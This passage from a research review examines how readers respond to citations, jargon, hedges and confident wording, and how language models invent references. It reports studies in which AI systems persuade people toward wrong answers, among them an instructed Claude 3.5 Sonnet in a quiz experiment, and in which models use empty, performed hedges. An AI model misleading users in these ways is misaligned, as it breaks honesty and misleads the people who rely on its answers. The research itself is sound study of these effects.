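The public and the researchers differed in many ways. The researchers knew their subjects, could open the cited papers and had agreed to take part in a research project. They also asked different kinds of questions and got answers that cited papers instead of web pages. Since none of these studies changed one factor at a time, nobody can say exactly how much each difference contributed.

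In Kuhle's model of when to check a paper, checking is better than trusting when *c* < (1 − *p*)*D*, that is, when the effort of checking is less than the chance of an error times the damage it would do. If acting on a wrong answer would waste an hour and 75% of answers are right, a check is worthwhile if it takes less than 15 minutes. If 98% are right, the limit falls to just over one minute. Expertise and access both reduce *c*, and higher stakes raise *D*.

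Giving readers access to sources seems to do little when the stakes are low. Ding and colleagues' participants could see a web address by moving the mouse, but for nine answers in ten they did not, and nothing depended on whether the answer was right. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that removes even that effort by showing the evidence next to each claim in answers to questions about research papers. The 26 participants said they trusted the language model less than they did with an ordinary interface, by a moderate 0.44 standard deviations. The study found no significant change in how much they relied on its answers, although several participants were short of time and edited little. With so few people, it could have missed a modest change.

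A plain statement about where an answer came from can have more effect. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed crowd workers two answers, one based on relevant passages and one based on poor passages or on the model's memory alone. The workers chose which they trusted more, then judged the same pair again with a truthful explanation attached. In the tests of source attribution, the explanation was a list of supporting passages for the better answer and a notice that the other had no traceable origin. Across all types of explanation, workers favoured the better answer in 84 of 300 judgments before seeing the explanation and in 165 afterwards. Because the notice identified the answer with no traceable origin, the experiment does not show that workers would have inspected the sources themselves.

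Sources mattered to these workers only when the question was factual. One wrote that "Sources are not needed for subjective questions". This finding comes from the workers' written comments, and there were only 21 workers, six of whom did 60% of the work. It is still plausible, because no source can settle a matter of taste, such as which Marvel film is best. It may also partly explain why the public is indifferent to whether citations support the claims, since only 19% of the questions people asked Miroyan and colleagues' chatbots were simple requests for a fact. It would not explain why irrelevant citations made an answer more popular.

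Expertise is probably the main reason the two groups of voters differed. A researcher often knows the cited paper already, or knows the field well enough to doubt that anyone found what the sentence claims, and so can judge whether the citation supports the claim without opening it. Checking support takes most other readers much more work, and the near misses on Miroyan and colleagues' site failed that check.

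The effect of the stakes has the least evidence, because readers in these experiments lost nothing if an answer was wrong. The employers on Freelancer.com, who did pay for bad hires, soon gave tailored proposals less weight. A doctor looking up a dose has far more reason to open a reference than someone earning two dollars for ten questions. But by the same formula, even careful readers have less reason to check as models improve, so fewer people will check the bad citations that remain.

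## Technical vocabulary and academic manner: how readers respond to them

Readers can check a citation by opening its source, but they can't check a technical term that way. Those who know the field can tell whether the term fits, while others have to guess from how the sentence sounds. People often ask chatbots about subjects they don't know well, so many who read a chatbot's technical terms are outsiders to the field.

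### Does the term change the claim?

Readers can test whether a technical term adds precision or only tone by deleting it or replacing it with an everyday word and checking whether the claim changes. The table applies this test to four invented sentences.

| Technical version | Plain version | Does the claim change? |
|---|---|---|
| The drug has a half-life of six hours. | The drug lasts six hours. | Yes |
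| The patients presented with pyrexia. | The patients had a fever. | No |
| We utilized a questionnaire. | We used a questionnaire. | No |
| Old panes are thicker at the base owing to viscous deformation. | Old panes are thicker at the bottom because glass flows. | No |

Readers of the plain sentence about the drug would think none is left after six hours, when half is still in the body. "Pyrexia" and "utilized" add only tone. The test checks only meaning, not truth, and the sentence about window panes is false in both versions.

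The test also takes some knowledge of the subject, so the outsiders who most need it are the least able to use it. A reader who doesn't know the word "half-life", for example, can't tell that "lasts" leaves something out.

Terms can lose precision over time. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) compared more than 37,000 computational linguistics papers from before and after ChatGPT's release. "Utilize" became more common and "use" less common. In some older papers, "utilize" meant getting the most out of something, while newer papers more often used it to mean "use". They attribute such changes in style partly to language models, because GPT-3.5 introduced many of the same words when they asked it to polish older passages.

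### Adding neuroscience to an explanation

The best-known experiments on scientific-sounding language are in *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008). Participants read descriptions of psychological findings and rated how satisfying an explanation of each was, from −3 to 3. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", which is that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only repeats the finding.

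Some versions of the explanation added that brain scans linked the effect to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. A reader could delete this without losing any explanatory content. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* points out that the added neuroscience mostly restated the description in neuroscientific terms.

The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations, but not experts' ratings. Experts liked good explanations less when the irrelevant neuroscience was included. Despite their neuroscience class, the students were, if anything, more attracted to the additions than the novices were.

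The explanations with neuroscience were also longer, so readers may have preferred them for their length. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) tested this by writing a long and a short version of every explanation. They lengthened the explanations without neuroscience by adding empty psychological wording, and shortened those with neuroscience by trimming the text. Undergraduates and online workers gave explanations with neuroscience an average rating of 0.34, compared with 0.11 for those without it. Long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12, so length and neuroscience each had a similar, small effect. The difference between good and bad explanations was about three times as large, with averages of 0.58 and −0.13.

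In a second experiment, participants compared a good explanation with a bad one and could choose either or call them equal. They chose the good one 63.5% of the time when neither mentioned the brain, 72.0% when both did, and 51.7% when only the bad one did. Undergraduates accounted for most of the drop. One online worker, however, dismissed the mentions of the brain as "mumbo jumbo about the frontal lobes".

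In the third experiment, some participants read explanations with plain phrases such as "brain scans" and "visual area", while others read versions with technical terms such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe". The technical terms made no measurable difference to ratings, which averaged about 0.29 in both groups. Weisberg and colleagues compared this with the average of −0.03 for explanations without neuroscience in the first experiment.

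The most famous evidence that jargon persuades people therefore mostly shows the effect of mentioning the brain. A 2016 follow-up by the same team found that people also prefer explanations that refer to a more basic science in other disciplines, such as explanations of biological findings that mention chemistry. A chatbot that attributed procrastination to "the front part of the brain" would probably be as persuasive as one that named the prefrontal cortex.

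### A meaningless equation

An equation is even harder for an outsider to judge. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees to read two published abstracts and rate the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food sharing in a foraging community and the other about the job prospects of people with criminal records. Eriksson added a sentence to one randomly chosen abstract, announcing a mathematical model of "sequential effects". Its equation came from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else the symbols could have stood for.

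The meaningless sentence raised ratings by 4.7 points on average, or about 0.22 of a standard deviation. The gain depended on the reader's field:

| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

The figures for mathematics and medicine are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson suspects that mathematical training explains the differences between fields, but the experiment did not test this, and participants reported their own qualifications.

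### Sixty experiments and a replication

Other experiments with irrelevant neuroscience have had mixed results. Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy*, combined 60 of them, all with laypeople. On average, adding neuroscience raised ratings of an explanation by 0.25 of a standard deviation. With an effect of that size, a layperson who reads the explanation with neuroscience would rate it higher than one who reads it without about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if neuroscience made no difference.

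Results varied widely around that average. The true effect in a new experiment could plausibly be from −0.22 to 0.72, so neuroscience may put readers off in some settings. Excluding eight outliers lowers the average to 0.20 and narrows the range to between 0 and 0.40. Even 0.20 may be too high, because small studies with null results seem to have gone unpublished. Of the four unpublished studies that Bennett and McLaughlin found, only one had a significant effect.

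Adding neuroscience affected how satisfied people felt and how well they thought they understood more than it affected how convincing they found a claim or their verdicts as mock jurors. It did not improve their actual understanding. The effect was larger when the same people saw material both with and without neuroscience. In one experiment, a brain picture raised ratings by half a standard deviation when it followed a version without one, but had no effect when it came first. Chatbot users usually see a single answer, so the smaller effects are probably a better guide to how they respond.

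*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) started from a lecture demonstration that repeatedly failed to produce the expected effect. Biology and biochemistry students at the University of Göttingen rated explanations of the curse of knowledge nearly every year from 2008 to 2022. On a scale from −2 to 2, the good explanation averaged 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it among 887 students. The bad explanation scored close to zero either way.

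Väth and colleagues ran a preregistered online experiment with 430 participants, ranging from people without a high school diploma to neuroscience professors. People at every level of expertise rated good explanations above bad ones, whether or not they contained neuroscience. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. By the study's estimates, this boost disappears somewhere between a science degree and a doctorate in neuroscience, and beyond that point irrelevant neuroscience lowers ratings.

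Readers who recognise quality can therefore still be swayed by irrelevant additions. They also distinguished only weakly between good explanations, which averaged 0.89 on a scale from −3 to 3, and bad ones, which averaged 0.20 even though they explained nothing. When the scores are this close, a small bonus for mentioning the brain can matter.

### When long words backfire

Readers sometimes think less of authors who use difficult words. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), Daniel Oppenheimer gave people texts in which longer words replaced shorter ones with much the same meaning. Readers found these versions harder to follow and judged their authors less intelligent.

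This is compatible with the results for neuroscience and equations. Most educated readers know that "utilize" means "use", so they can see that the longer word is unnecessary and may hold the extra effort against the author. They can't tell whether an equation they don't understand is unnecessary. This explanation is plausible, though none of these experiments compared the two kinds of difficulty directly.

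Language models also choose longer words than people do, but readers don't necessarily find the result harder to follow. In a pilot study, Miletić and Falk asked 20 computational linguists to compare passages from papers in their field with versions that GPT-3.5 had polished. The polished passages generally had longer and more complex words, yet the experts preferred them for clarity by 0.38 standard deviations. This is not very surprising, since some of the prompts had asked for better readability. For trustworthiness, the experts preferred the polished passages by only 0.10 standard deviations, which fell just short of statistical significance.

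### Abstracts written or edited by models

Experts are not much better than chance at telling who wrote an abstract. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, recruited 69 people with a background in machine learning, most of whom had or were pursuing doctorates. For each of three papers, participants saw the original abstract, a version that a small open model had edited, and one that the model had written from the full paper. The researchers told about half the participants which was which and asked the rest to guess.

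Participants correctly guessed how an abstract was written 35 times out of 98, when chance would give about 33. They mistook 20 of the 33 fully model-written abstracts for unaided human work. One participant thought a model-written abstract came from "a well educated researcher", while another attributed the "unnecessarily complicated phrases" in a human-written abstract to a model.

Among participants who knew how each abstract was produced, 55% preferred the edited version. Those who didn't know had no clear favourite, so the preference was probably due more to the label than to the writing. Comments on the model-written abstracts most often mentioned technical vocabulary without concrete results (22 times), but participants complained about missing figures in the human abstracts too. They evidently noticed empty technical language but could not tell from it who had written an abstract.

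All of these abstracts described real, peer-reviewed research, so the study can't show whether the same readers would have noticed a false claim in equally good prose.

### Wrong answers in an expert's manner

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested how people respond when an AI's answer is wrong. They showed 205 people exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Most of the answers were wrong, and the explanations varied in reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

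Participants based their trust on the explanation itself in about 65% of cases. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. When participants relied on their own knowledge, they trusted right answers much more than wrong ones (5.76 against 4.47), but they did this for only about a fifth to a quarter of the answers.

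Wrong answers kept most of their trust when the explanation resembled expert writing. The most persuasive explanations generally combined authoritative evidence, such as citations or statistics, with a neutral tone and a kind of reasoning that suited the field. Flattery and emotional appeals mostly did worse than neutrality. The subject also made a large difference:

| Subject | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
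|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

In medicine and business, participants trusted wrong answers more than right ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that explanations in such fields can sound factual and authoritative even when the answer is wrong, while in mathematics or law readers can sometimes follow the reasoning and find the error. On easy questions, trust fell from 4.98 for right answers to 3.69 for wrong ones, but on hard questions participants trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. People without a bachelor's degree trusted wrong answers 0.19 points less than right ones, compared with 0.56 for those with a bachelor's degree and 0.59 for those with a master's.

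These results probably overstate the risk from a chatbot's ordinary mistakes, because Fan and colleagues set out to make wrong answers persuasive and discarded the least convincing explanations. The averages of 4.53 and 4.59 also leave out every case in which a participant relied on their own knowledge, so they describe people who had little except the explanation to rely on. But people who ask a chatbot a question are often in the same position, because they don't know the answer.

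### How large the effect is, and for whom

Mentioning neuroscience or including a meaningless equation raises laypeople's ratings of quality or satisfaction by about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect on belief is probably smaller. Suppose half of lay readers would accept a certain wrong answer in plain words, and their willingness to accept it follows a bell curve. A shift of 0.25 standard deviations would raise the share who accept it to 60%, and a shift of 0.10 would raise it to 54%. Such a change is hard to notice in any one reader, but among a million readers, 40,000 to 100,000 more would accept the answer.

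Technical terms alone may have little or no effect on readers. An experiment comparing them with plain references to the brain found no difference, and words taken from a thesaurus can make an author look worse. Readers seem to respond more to signs of a respected science or method than to difficult vocabulary.

Experts are mostly not swayed by technical language, but only in their own subject. Bennett and McLaughlin note that irrelevant neuroscience also impresses scientists from other fields, and that resisting it seems to require at least a degree in a relevant subject. A cardiologist who asks a chatbot about contract law is a layperson, and is probably about as easy to impress as anyone else.

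## Hedges and confident wording: how readers respond to them

Hedges such as "probably" and "I'm not sure" could be the most useful part of scholarly style for readers who can't check a claim. They mark where the writer has doubts, and anyone who reads English understands them, whereas outsiders often can't tell whether a technical term fits. Hedges only help if writers use them on the claims they doubt and readers act on them.

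### Reporting doubt and sounding careful

A hedge does two jobs. It reports that a claim is uncertain, and it shows the writer to be a careful scholar. Often one phrase does both, but a phrase can also make a writer sound careful without reporting any particular doubt. A *performed hedge* is a phrase that sounds cautious but does not say what is uncertain, how uncertain it is, or why. Compare three invented sentences:

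| Type | Sentence |
|---|---|
| No hedge | The drug lowers blood pressure in people over 75. |
| Hedge with a degree and a reason | The drug probably lowers blood pressure in people over 75, but only 40 of the 900 patients in the trial were that old. |
| Performed hedge | The drug's effect on blood pressure in people over 75 is part of a complex and evolving picture. |

In the second sentence, "probably" shows how confident the writer is, and the number of older patients explains why. A reader who wants to know more can look for a trial with more people over 75. The last sentence would fit almost any drug. It doesn't even include the claim that the drug lowers blood pressure, so no trial could prove it wrong.

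Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, calls this "performed hesitancy". The term covers stock remarks about complexity, such as saying that a topic "admits no easy answers", and remarks like "It depends on how one defines causation" from a writer who doesn't give the definitions. Bakhshi contrasts both with genuine markers of uncertainty, which include "may", "probably" and phrases that name the evidence, such as "judging by the biopsy results".

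A bare "may" is a borderline case because it gives no reason for doubt and only a vague degree of it. Bakhshi still counts it as a genuine hedge because it weakens a specific claim. A genuine hedge can be in the wrong place, like the "may" in the invented passage about window glass. Checking whether hedges fall on the statements that turn out to be wrong requires a separate measurement.

*How message appeals and prior product use influence information processing*, a study of advertising for genetic tests, uses Hyland's distinction between two kinds of hedge. *Lexical* hedges are single words or short phrases, such as "could", and *discourse-based* hedges are whole sentences about a study's limitations. Readers seem to respond to the two quite differently.

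### "I'm not sure, but..."

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested what people do when an AI system says outright that it is unsure. In September 2023, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, chosen to be too hard for most laypeople. Of these, 290 also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft Copilot's answers. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

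One group saw no hedges. A second group saw answers half of which began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...", and for a third group, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems...". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so wrong answers were no more likely to have a hedge than right ones.

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Gave the correct answer |
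|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" significantly lowered participants' agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear" had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. The difference between the two wordings was not significant either, so the experiment doesn't establish that first-person hedges work better. Participants without the AI were the most accurate. Nearly all of them searched the web, while the AI was wrong half the time.

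Random hedges carry no information about which answers are wrong, so it may seem odd that they helped. An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues explains why:

| Wording and AI's answer | People correct, answer not hedged | People correct, answer hedged |
|---|---|---|
| First-person, AI right | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| First-person, AI wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal, AI right | 94.8% | 83.1% |
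| Impersonal, AI wrong | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Hedges made people doubt right answers as well as wrong ones, but people's accuracy rose more on the wrong answers than it fell on the right ones, which is a net benefit when the AI is right half the time. For an AI that is right with probability *p*, these estimates imply that an impersonal hedge placed at random changes users' accuracy by 15.2(1 − *p*) − 11.7*p* percentage points, which is positive only while *p* is below about 57%. For first-person hedges the limit is about 74%. The estimates are rough, but many current models are right more often than that on many subjects, so hedging at random would now probably do more harm than good. Hedges help users of a good model only if they fall mainly on its wrong answers.

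The first-person hedges may also have made people more careful in general. When the AI gave a wrong answer with no hedge, people in the first-person group got 43.6% of questions right, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw hedges and 32.8% in the impersonal group. These figures come from separate statistical models, so the comparison is approximate. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system again, rating their willingness at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.36 in the impersonal group. This gives a company that wants to keep its users some reason to prefer the impersonal wording.

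Hedges prompted some people to check. In the first-person group, participants said they had done their own internet search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. Most of the 186 people who saw hedges thought the system could not answer the question properly, for instance because it had found conflicting information. Only a few suspected that the hedge was there just to make a good impression. One of them thought its purpose was "to appear more human, encourage confidence, and appear thoughtful".

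Scholarly prose mostly uses impersonal hedges, such as "it remains unclear whether". People who saw impersonal hedges were less likely than people who saw first-person hedges to blame the system's limitations (7.4% against 20.7%) and more likely to blame conflicting sources or a hard question. So if a chatbot writes "the evidence is unclear" when the evidence is clear but the model lacks it, the chatbot gives a misleading reason for doubt, even if the doubt is justified.

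### Confident wording and missed errors

Confident wording makes people less likely to notice mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one AI explanation of whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The researchers planted errors in many of the explanations, such as a contradiction, an invented detail or a missing step. They also varied the tone by changing a few words, using "might" and "seems" in hedged versions and "definitely" and "without doubt" in confident ones.

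When the explanation was hedged, 50.4% of participants reported an error in the reasoning, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 40.5% for confident wording. The difference between confident and neutral wording was statistically significant, but hedging barely improved on neutral wording. This may be partly because the neutral versions already contained words such as "likely". Confident wording reduced error reporting most when the error was a missing step, which was already the hardest kind to notice.

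The tone made almost no difference to how much people agreed with the AI's verdict or said they trusted it. The averages for the three tones were within 0.15 points of each other on 7-point scales. From the trust ratings alone, one would have concluded that tone didn't matter. People who missed an error trusted the AI about as much as people whose explanation contained no error (averages of 3.12 and 3.23), while those who noticed one averaged 1.99.

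Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, isolated the effect of wording by hiding the answer. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. For each of French, German and Japanese, 45 bilingual people did half the task in that language and half in English.

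People relied on an answer about 65% of the time when its opening words expressed strong certainty. Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely even more on plain statements, such as "The answer is...", than on emphatic ones. Readers evidently treat a missing hedge as a sign of confidence, so a model can sound sure without emphatic wording.

The same hedge can also have less effect on readers in one language than in another. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was asked to express certainty or doubt in its answers, 59% of the expressions it used in Japanese were weak, compared with about 4% in English, which matches a known difference between the languages. But the same bilingual people relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, which offset the extra caution. They also relied more on strongly worded answers in Japanese (78.9%, compared with 66.3% in English).

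Rathi and colleagues multiplied these reliance rates by how often GPT-4o was wrong when it used strong wording. The result, which they call overreliance risk, was 11.7% in Japanese and 7.5% in English. These figures are only illustrative, because the error rates come from exam questions in many subjects while the reliance rates come from geography questions. GPT-4o is also an old model now, though readers' behaviour is less likely to have changed.

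Giving less weight to a common hedge can be reasonable. As the arithmetic in the worked example on polished papers shows, a hedge is evidence of error only if writers use it more often with wrong statements than with right ones. If people say "I think" mainly to be polite, they use it about equally often with right and wrong statements, and a listener can ignore it. Similarly, if chatbots call every subject complex, readers may learn to skip their warnings, including important ones.

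### Whether hedging costs trust

Scientists and journalists often worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. Experiments on whether it does have had mixed results, partly because they tested different kinds of hedge.

One-word hedges do not seem to reduce readers' trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reviews earlier experiments in which putting "estimated" or "around" before a number had no effect on trust in the number or its source. In another experiment it cites, "may" and "possibly" made statements seem more complex but no less credible. One likely reason is that readers hardly notice such words. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, which reports five large experiments, found that people recognised uncertainty whether it was expressed in words or numbers, except when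 the only sign of it was a word such as "estimated" or "about".

In the five experiments, more explicit statements of uncertainty slightly reduced trust when they were in words, but there was little sign that numerical ranges did. In a COVID-19 study, however, people who saw a range for future deaths expressed less trust in scientists generally than people who saw a single figure. The subject may explain why the results differ, since a forecast of pandemic deaths is more alarming and more political than most statistics.

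Explaining a study's limitations can increase trust. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which college students read news articles about cancer research, for example on whether lycopene, a pigment in tomatoes, can prevent prostate cancer. When the lead scientist pointed out the research's limitations, students rated the scientist and the journalists as more trustworthy, but their ratings of expertise did not change.

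These results may fit together fairly well because readers overlook small hedges, treat an unexplained doubt as a mild warning, and give credit to writers who explain the weaknesses of their own work. The experiments differed in too many other ways to prove this explanation. If it is right, a writer risks little by explaining the reason for a doubt.

Lower trust isn't always a drawback, either. Of the three groups in Kim and colleagues' experiment that had access to the system, the one least willing to use it again was also the most accurate. Readers should trust doubtful claims less, and a hedge can warn them only if it sometimes lowers their trust.

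### How language models hedge

Studies of how often language models hedge seem to contradict each other. In one, people hedged considerably more than models, while in another, models used twice as many performed hedges as people.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants took a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader who argued for either the right answer or the wrong one. The persuader was either a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with humans. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%.

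Per word, people used hedges about 40% more often than Claude and DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model tested in a follow-up. Claude's side of a chat still contained more hedges in total because it wrote about five times as many words per question. Hedging less doesn't seem to have made Claude more persuasive, since the share of hedges in a persuader's messages didn't predict whether participants complied. The share of extreme words such as "absolutely" and "completely" did predict compliance, and the researchers estimate that these words account for about 1.5 points of Claude's advantage of nearly 8. That estimate is exploratory, and such words may simply accompany other persuasive features.

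Claude's lead over human persuaders also shrank, from about 13 points on the first question, by roughly one point with each question after that. Participants who stayed sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one complied with Claude 60.5% of the time from then on, instead of 72.6%. Compliance with human persuaders did not drop in this way. Confident wording therefore seems to work best on readers who never find out that the answer was wrong.

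The second result is Bakhshi's. He compared 75 essays by language models with 75 by human experts, from publications such as *Aeon* and *The New Yorker*, and 75 by non-experts. All the human essays date from before ChatGPT's release. The models included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives his averages per 100 sentences, with the performed share worked out from them:

| Writers | Performed hedges | Genuine markers | Performed share |
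|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 11.4 | 24.2 | 32% |
| Human experts | 5.7 | 28.3 | 17% |
| Human non-experts | 5.8 | 18.2 | 24% |

The models used performed hedges at twice the human rate, or about one in every nine sentences. Both human groups used them equally often, so they don't seem to be a mark of inexperience. The models used slightly fewer genuine markers than the experts did. (The genuine markers are not all hedges, because Bakhshi also counts words such as "certainly" and statements of evidence such as "we measured".)

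Both results can be true because the studies counted different things. Liu and colleagues used a list of hedging words based on Hyland's work. The list includes "maybe", "probably" and "would" but not "complex", "nuanced" or "it depends". A writer who replaced "this is probably true" with "this is a nuanced question" would score lower on Liu's measure and higher on Bakhshi's.

The models also had very different instructions. Liu and colleagues told them to win people over, keep messages short and leave out disclaimers. Bakhshi told them to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty. How much a model hedges evidently depends heavily on the task, so neither study gives a general rate. Models can also drop a paper's hedges when they summarise it, however much they hedge in their own essays.

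Bakhshi's result is the weaker of the two. He is the study's only author, and he used a language model to label the texts and did not systematically compare its labels with human ones. The model labeled hedges one sentence at a time. If a writer says that the evidence is complex and explains why in the next sentence, the first sentence could still count as a performed hedge. This could happen with human writing too, so it would distort the comparison only if human and AI-generated texts differ in how often the next sentence explains a hedge.

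A more serious problem is that the models were instructed to engage with uncertainty and the human writers were not. Bakhshi thinks this instruction probably reduced the models' performed hedging. It seems at least as likely to have increased it, since a model that has to discuss uncertainty may raise general doubts when it has no specific ones. His figures are consistent with an increase. Phrases about complexity were only about 60% more common per essay in the models' texts than in the experts', so much of the difference must come from remarks like "it depends on how one defines causation". The models also left the question open at the end of 24.0% of their essays, compared with 2.7% for experts.

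The texts were magazine-style essays, and researchers may hedge differently in papers. Bakhshi's study is reasonable evidence that models produce many performed hedges when asked to discuss uncertainty, but much weaker evidence about how they hedge in a literature review or an ordinary chatbot answer.

None of these experiments tested how readers respond to performed hedges. A phrase like "a complex and evolving picture" might make readers more cautious, as "I'm not sure" did. It might also earn the writer some of the trust that students gave to scientists who explained their study's limitations, even though the phrase explains none. Kim and colleagues' design could test this with one more group, shown answers that begin "This is a complex and evolving area, but...". If that group trusted the system more but caught no more of its errors, the hedge would be working as a credibility cue rather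 than a warning.

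## How training on papers teaches the form of a reference without its content

Most readers in the citation experiments never checked where a citation led, so an invented one would probably have impressed them about as much as a real one. Language models can easily invent references because pretraining teaches the general form of a reference much better than the details of any one paper.

### Writing one reference

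Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that sorts customers by how recently, how often and how much they have bought. The model returned a correctly formatted reference to a 2010 paper that does not exist. Almost every part of it resembles something real:

| Part | What GPT-4.1 wrote | Real counterpart |
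|---|---|---|
| Authors | P. Chitturi, B. Raghunathan and two others | Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan, co-authors of a marketing paper |
| Title | "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | "RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for customer base analysis", a 2005 paper by other people |
| Journal | *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice* | A real journal |
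| Volume and issue | 12(1) | Plausible for 2010, since volume 9 appeared in 2008 |

The model wrote this from left to right, one piece at a time. After a request for references, the likeliest start is a surname, and a question about marketing makes marketing researchers' surnames more likely. "Chitturi" then makes "Raghunathan" more likely, because the two names occur together in real reference lists. After the last author, the requested format calls for a year in brackets. The topic makes "RFM and CLV: Using" a likely start for the title, because a real title starts that way. Many endings are possible from there, and GPT-4.1 produced a general phrase about customer data instead of "iso-value curves". The title makes a marketing journal likely, and the journal's name makes a low volume number likely. None of these steps compares the whole reference with a list of real papers. (Niimi matched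 the parts to real papers by resemblance, so this account of their origins is probable, not certain.)

A model can combine real authors, titles and journals into a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. Suppose it has learned 20 papers on a topic, all with different authors, titles and journals, and picks an author, a title and a journal separately. There are 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 possible combinations, and only 20 of them, or 1 in 400, are real papers. Actual models do much better because each part of the reference they write changes the probabilities for the next. If a model has seen a famous paper cited thousands of times, the title can make the right journal almost certain. For an obscure paper, the link between title and journal is weak, but the pattern of surname, year, title and journal is just as strong because the model has seen it in millions of references.

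Some parts of a reference are harder to get right than others. The topic helps to predict the words of a title, but it gives little help with a DOI, the permanent code that identifies a paper online. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which models that cited real papers were most accurate on titles and least accurate on DOIs. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) collected about 12,000 computer science references from each of several models and found that authors' names were the least accurate part for every model. The rankings may differ because the first covers only references to real papers.

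A reference can also be partly real. When Niimi asked about transformers, a type of neural network, GPT-4.1 gave the correct title, year and first author of a 2022 paper. It then listed four co-authors, but the real paper has seven, and only one surname matched.

### "Studies have shown" and invented statistics

The same process can probably produce phrases and numbers that look like evidence but have no source. This is an inference from how models write, not an experimental result.

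"Studies have shown that" comes before true and false claims of every kind, so a model can learn to put it before almost any claim. The model can then complete the sentence with anything that sounds like a research finding. Unlike an invented reference, "studies have shown" doesn't name anything that a reader could search for.

Counts of invented references miss phrases such as "studies have shown". In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models about research topics, with and without requesting references. Without the request, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal reference, and Naser concludes that models invent references because people ask for them. But Naser's software counted a reference in these answers only if it had at least two of three features: an author and year, a journal or conference name, and a DOI or volume and page numbers. An answer full of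 "studies have shown" would have counted as having no references.

Statistics work much like references. Research papers give exact figures, so a model that has learned their style will tend to give one too, as in the invented sentence "In a survey of 1,204 nurses, 62% reported poor sleep." The topic narrows the range, since 62% is more plausible than 3%, but the model would need a record of that particular survey to favour 62% over 58% or 67%. Without that record, it spreads its probability over many numbers, and the one it selects looks as precise as a figure it has stored.

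### Facts that appear only once

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three models for the title of Adam Kalai's 2001 dissertation. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama gave three different titles and the years 2002, 2005 and 2007, all of them wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025; revised in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026) offers a statistical explanation for such errors. For facts that follow no pattern, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once.

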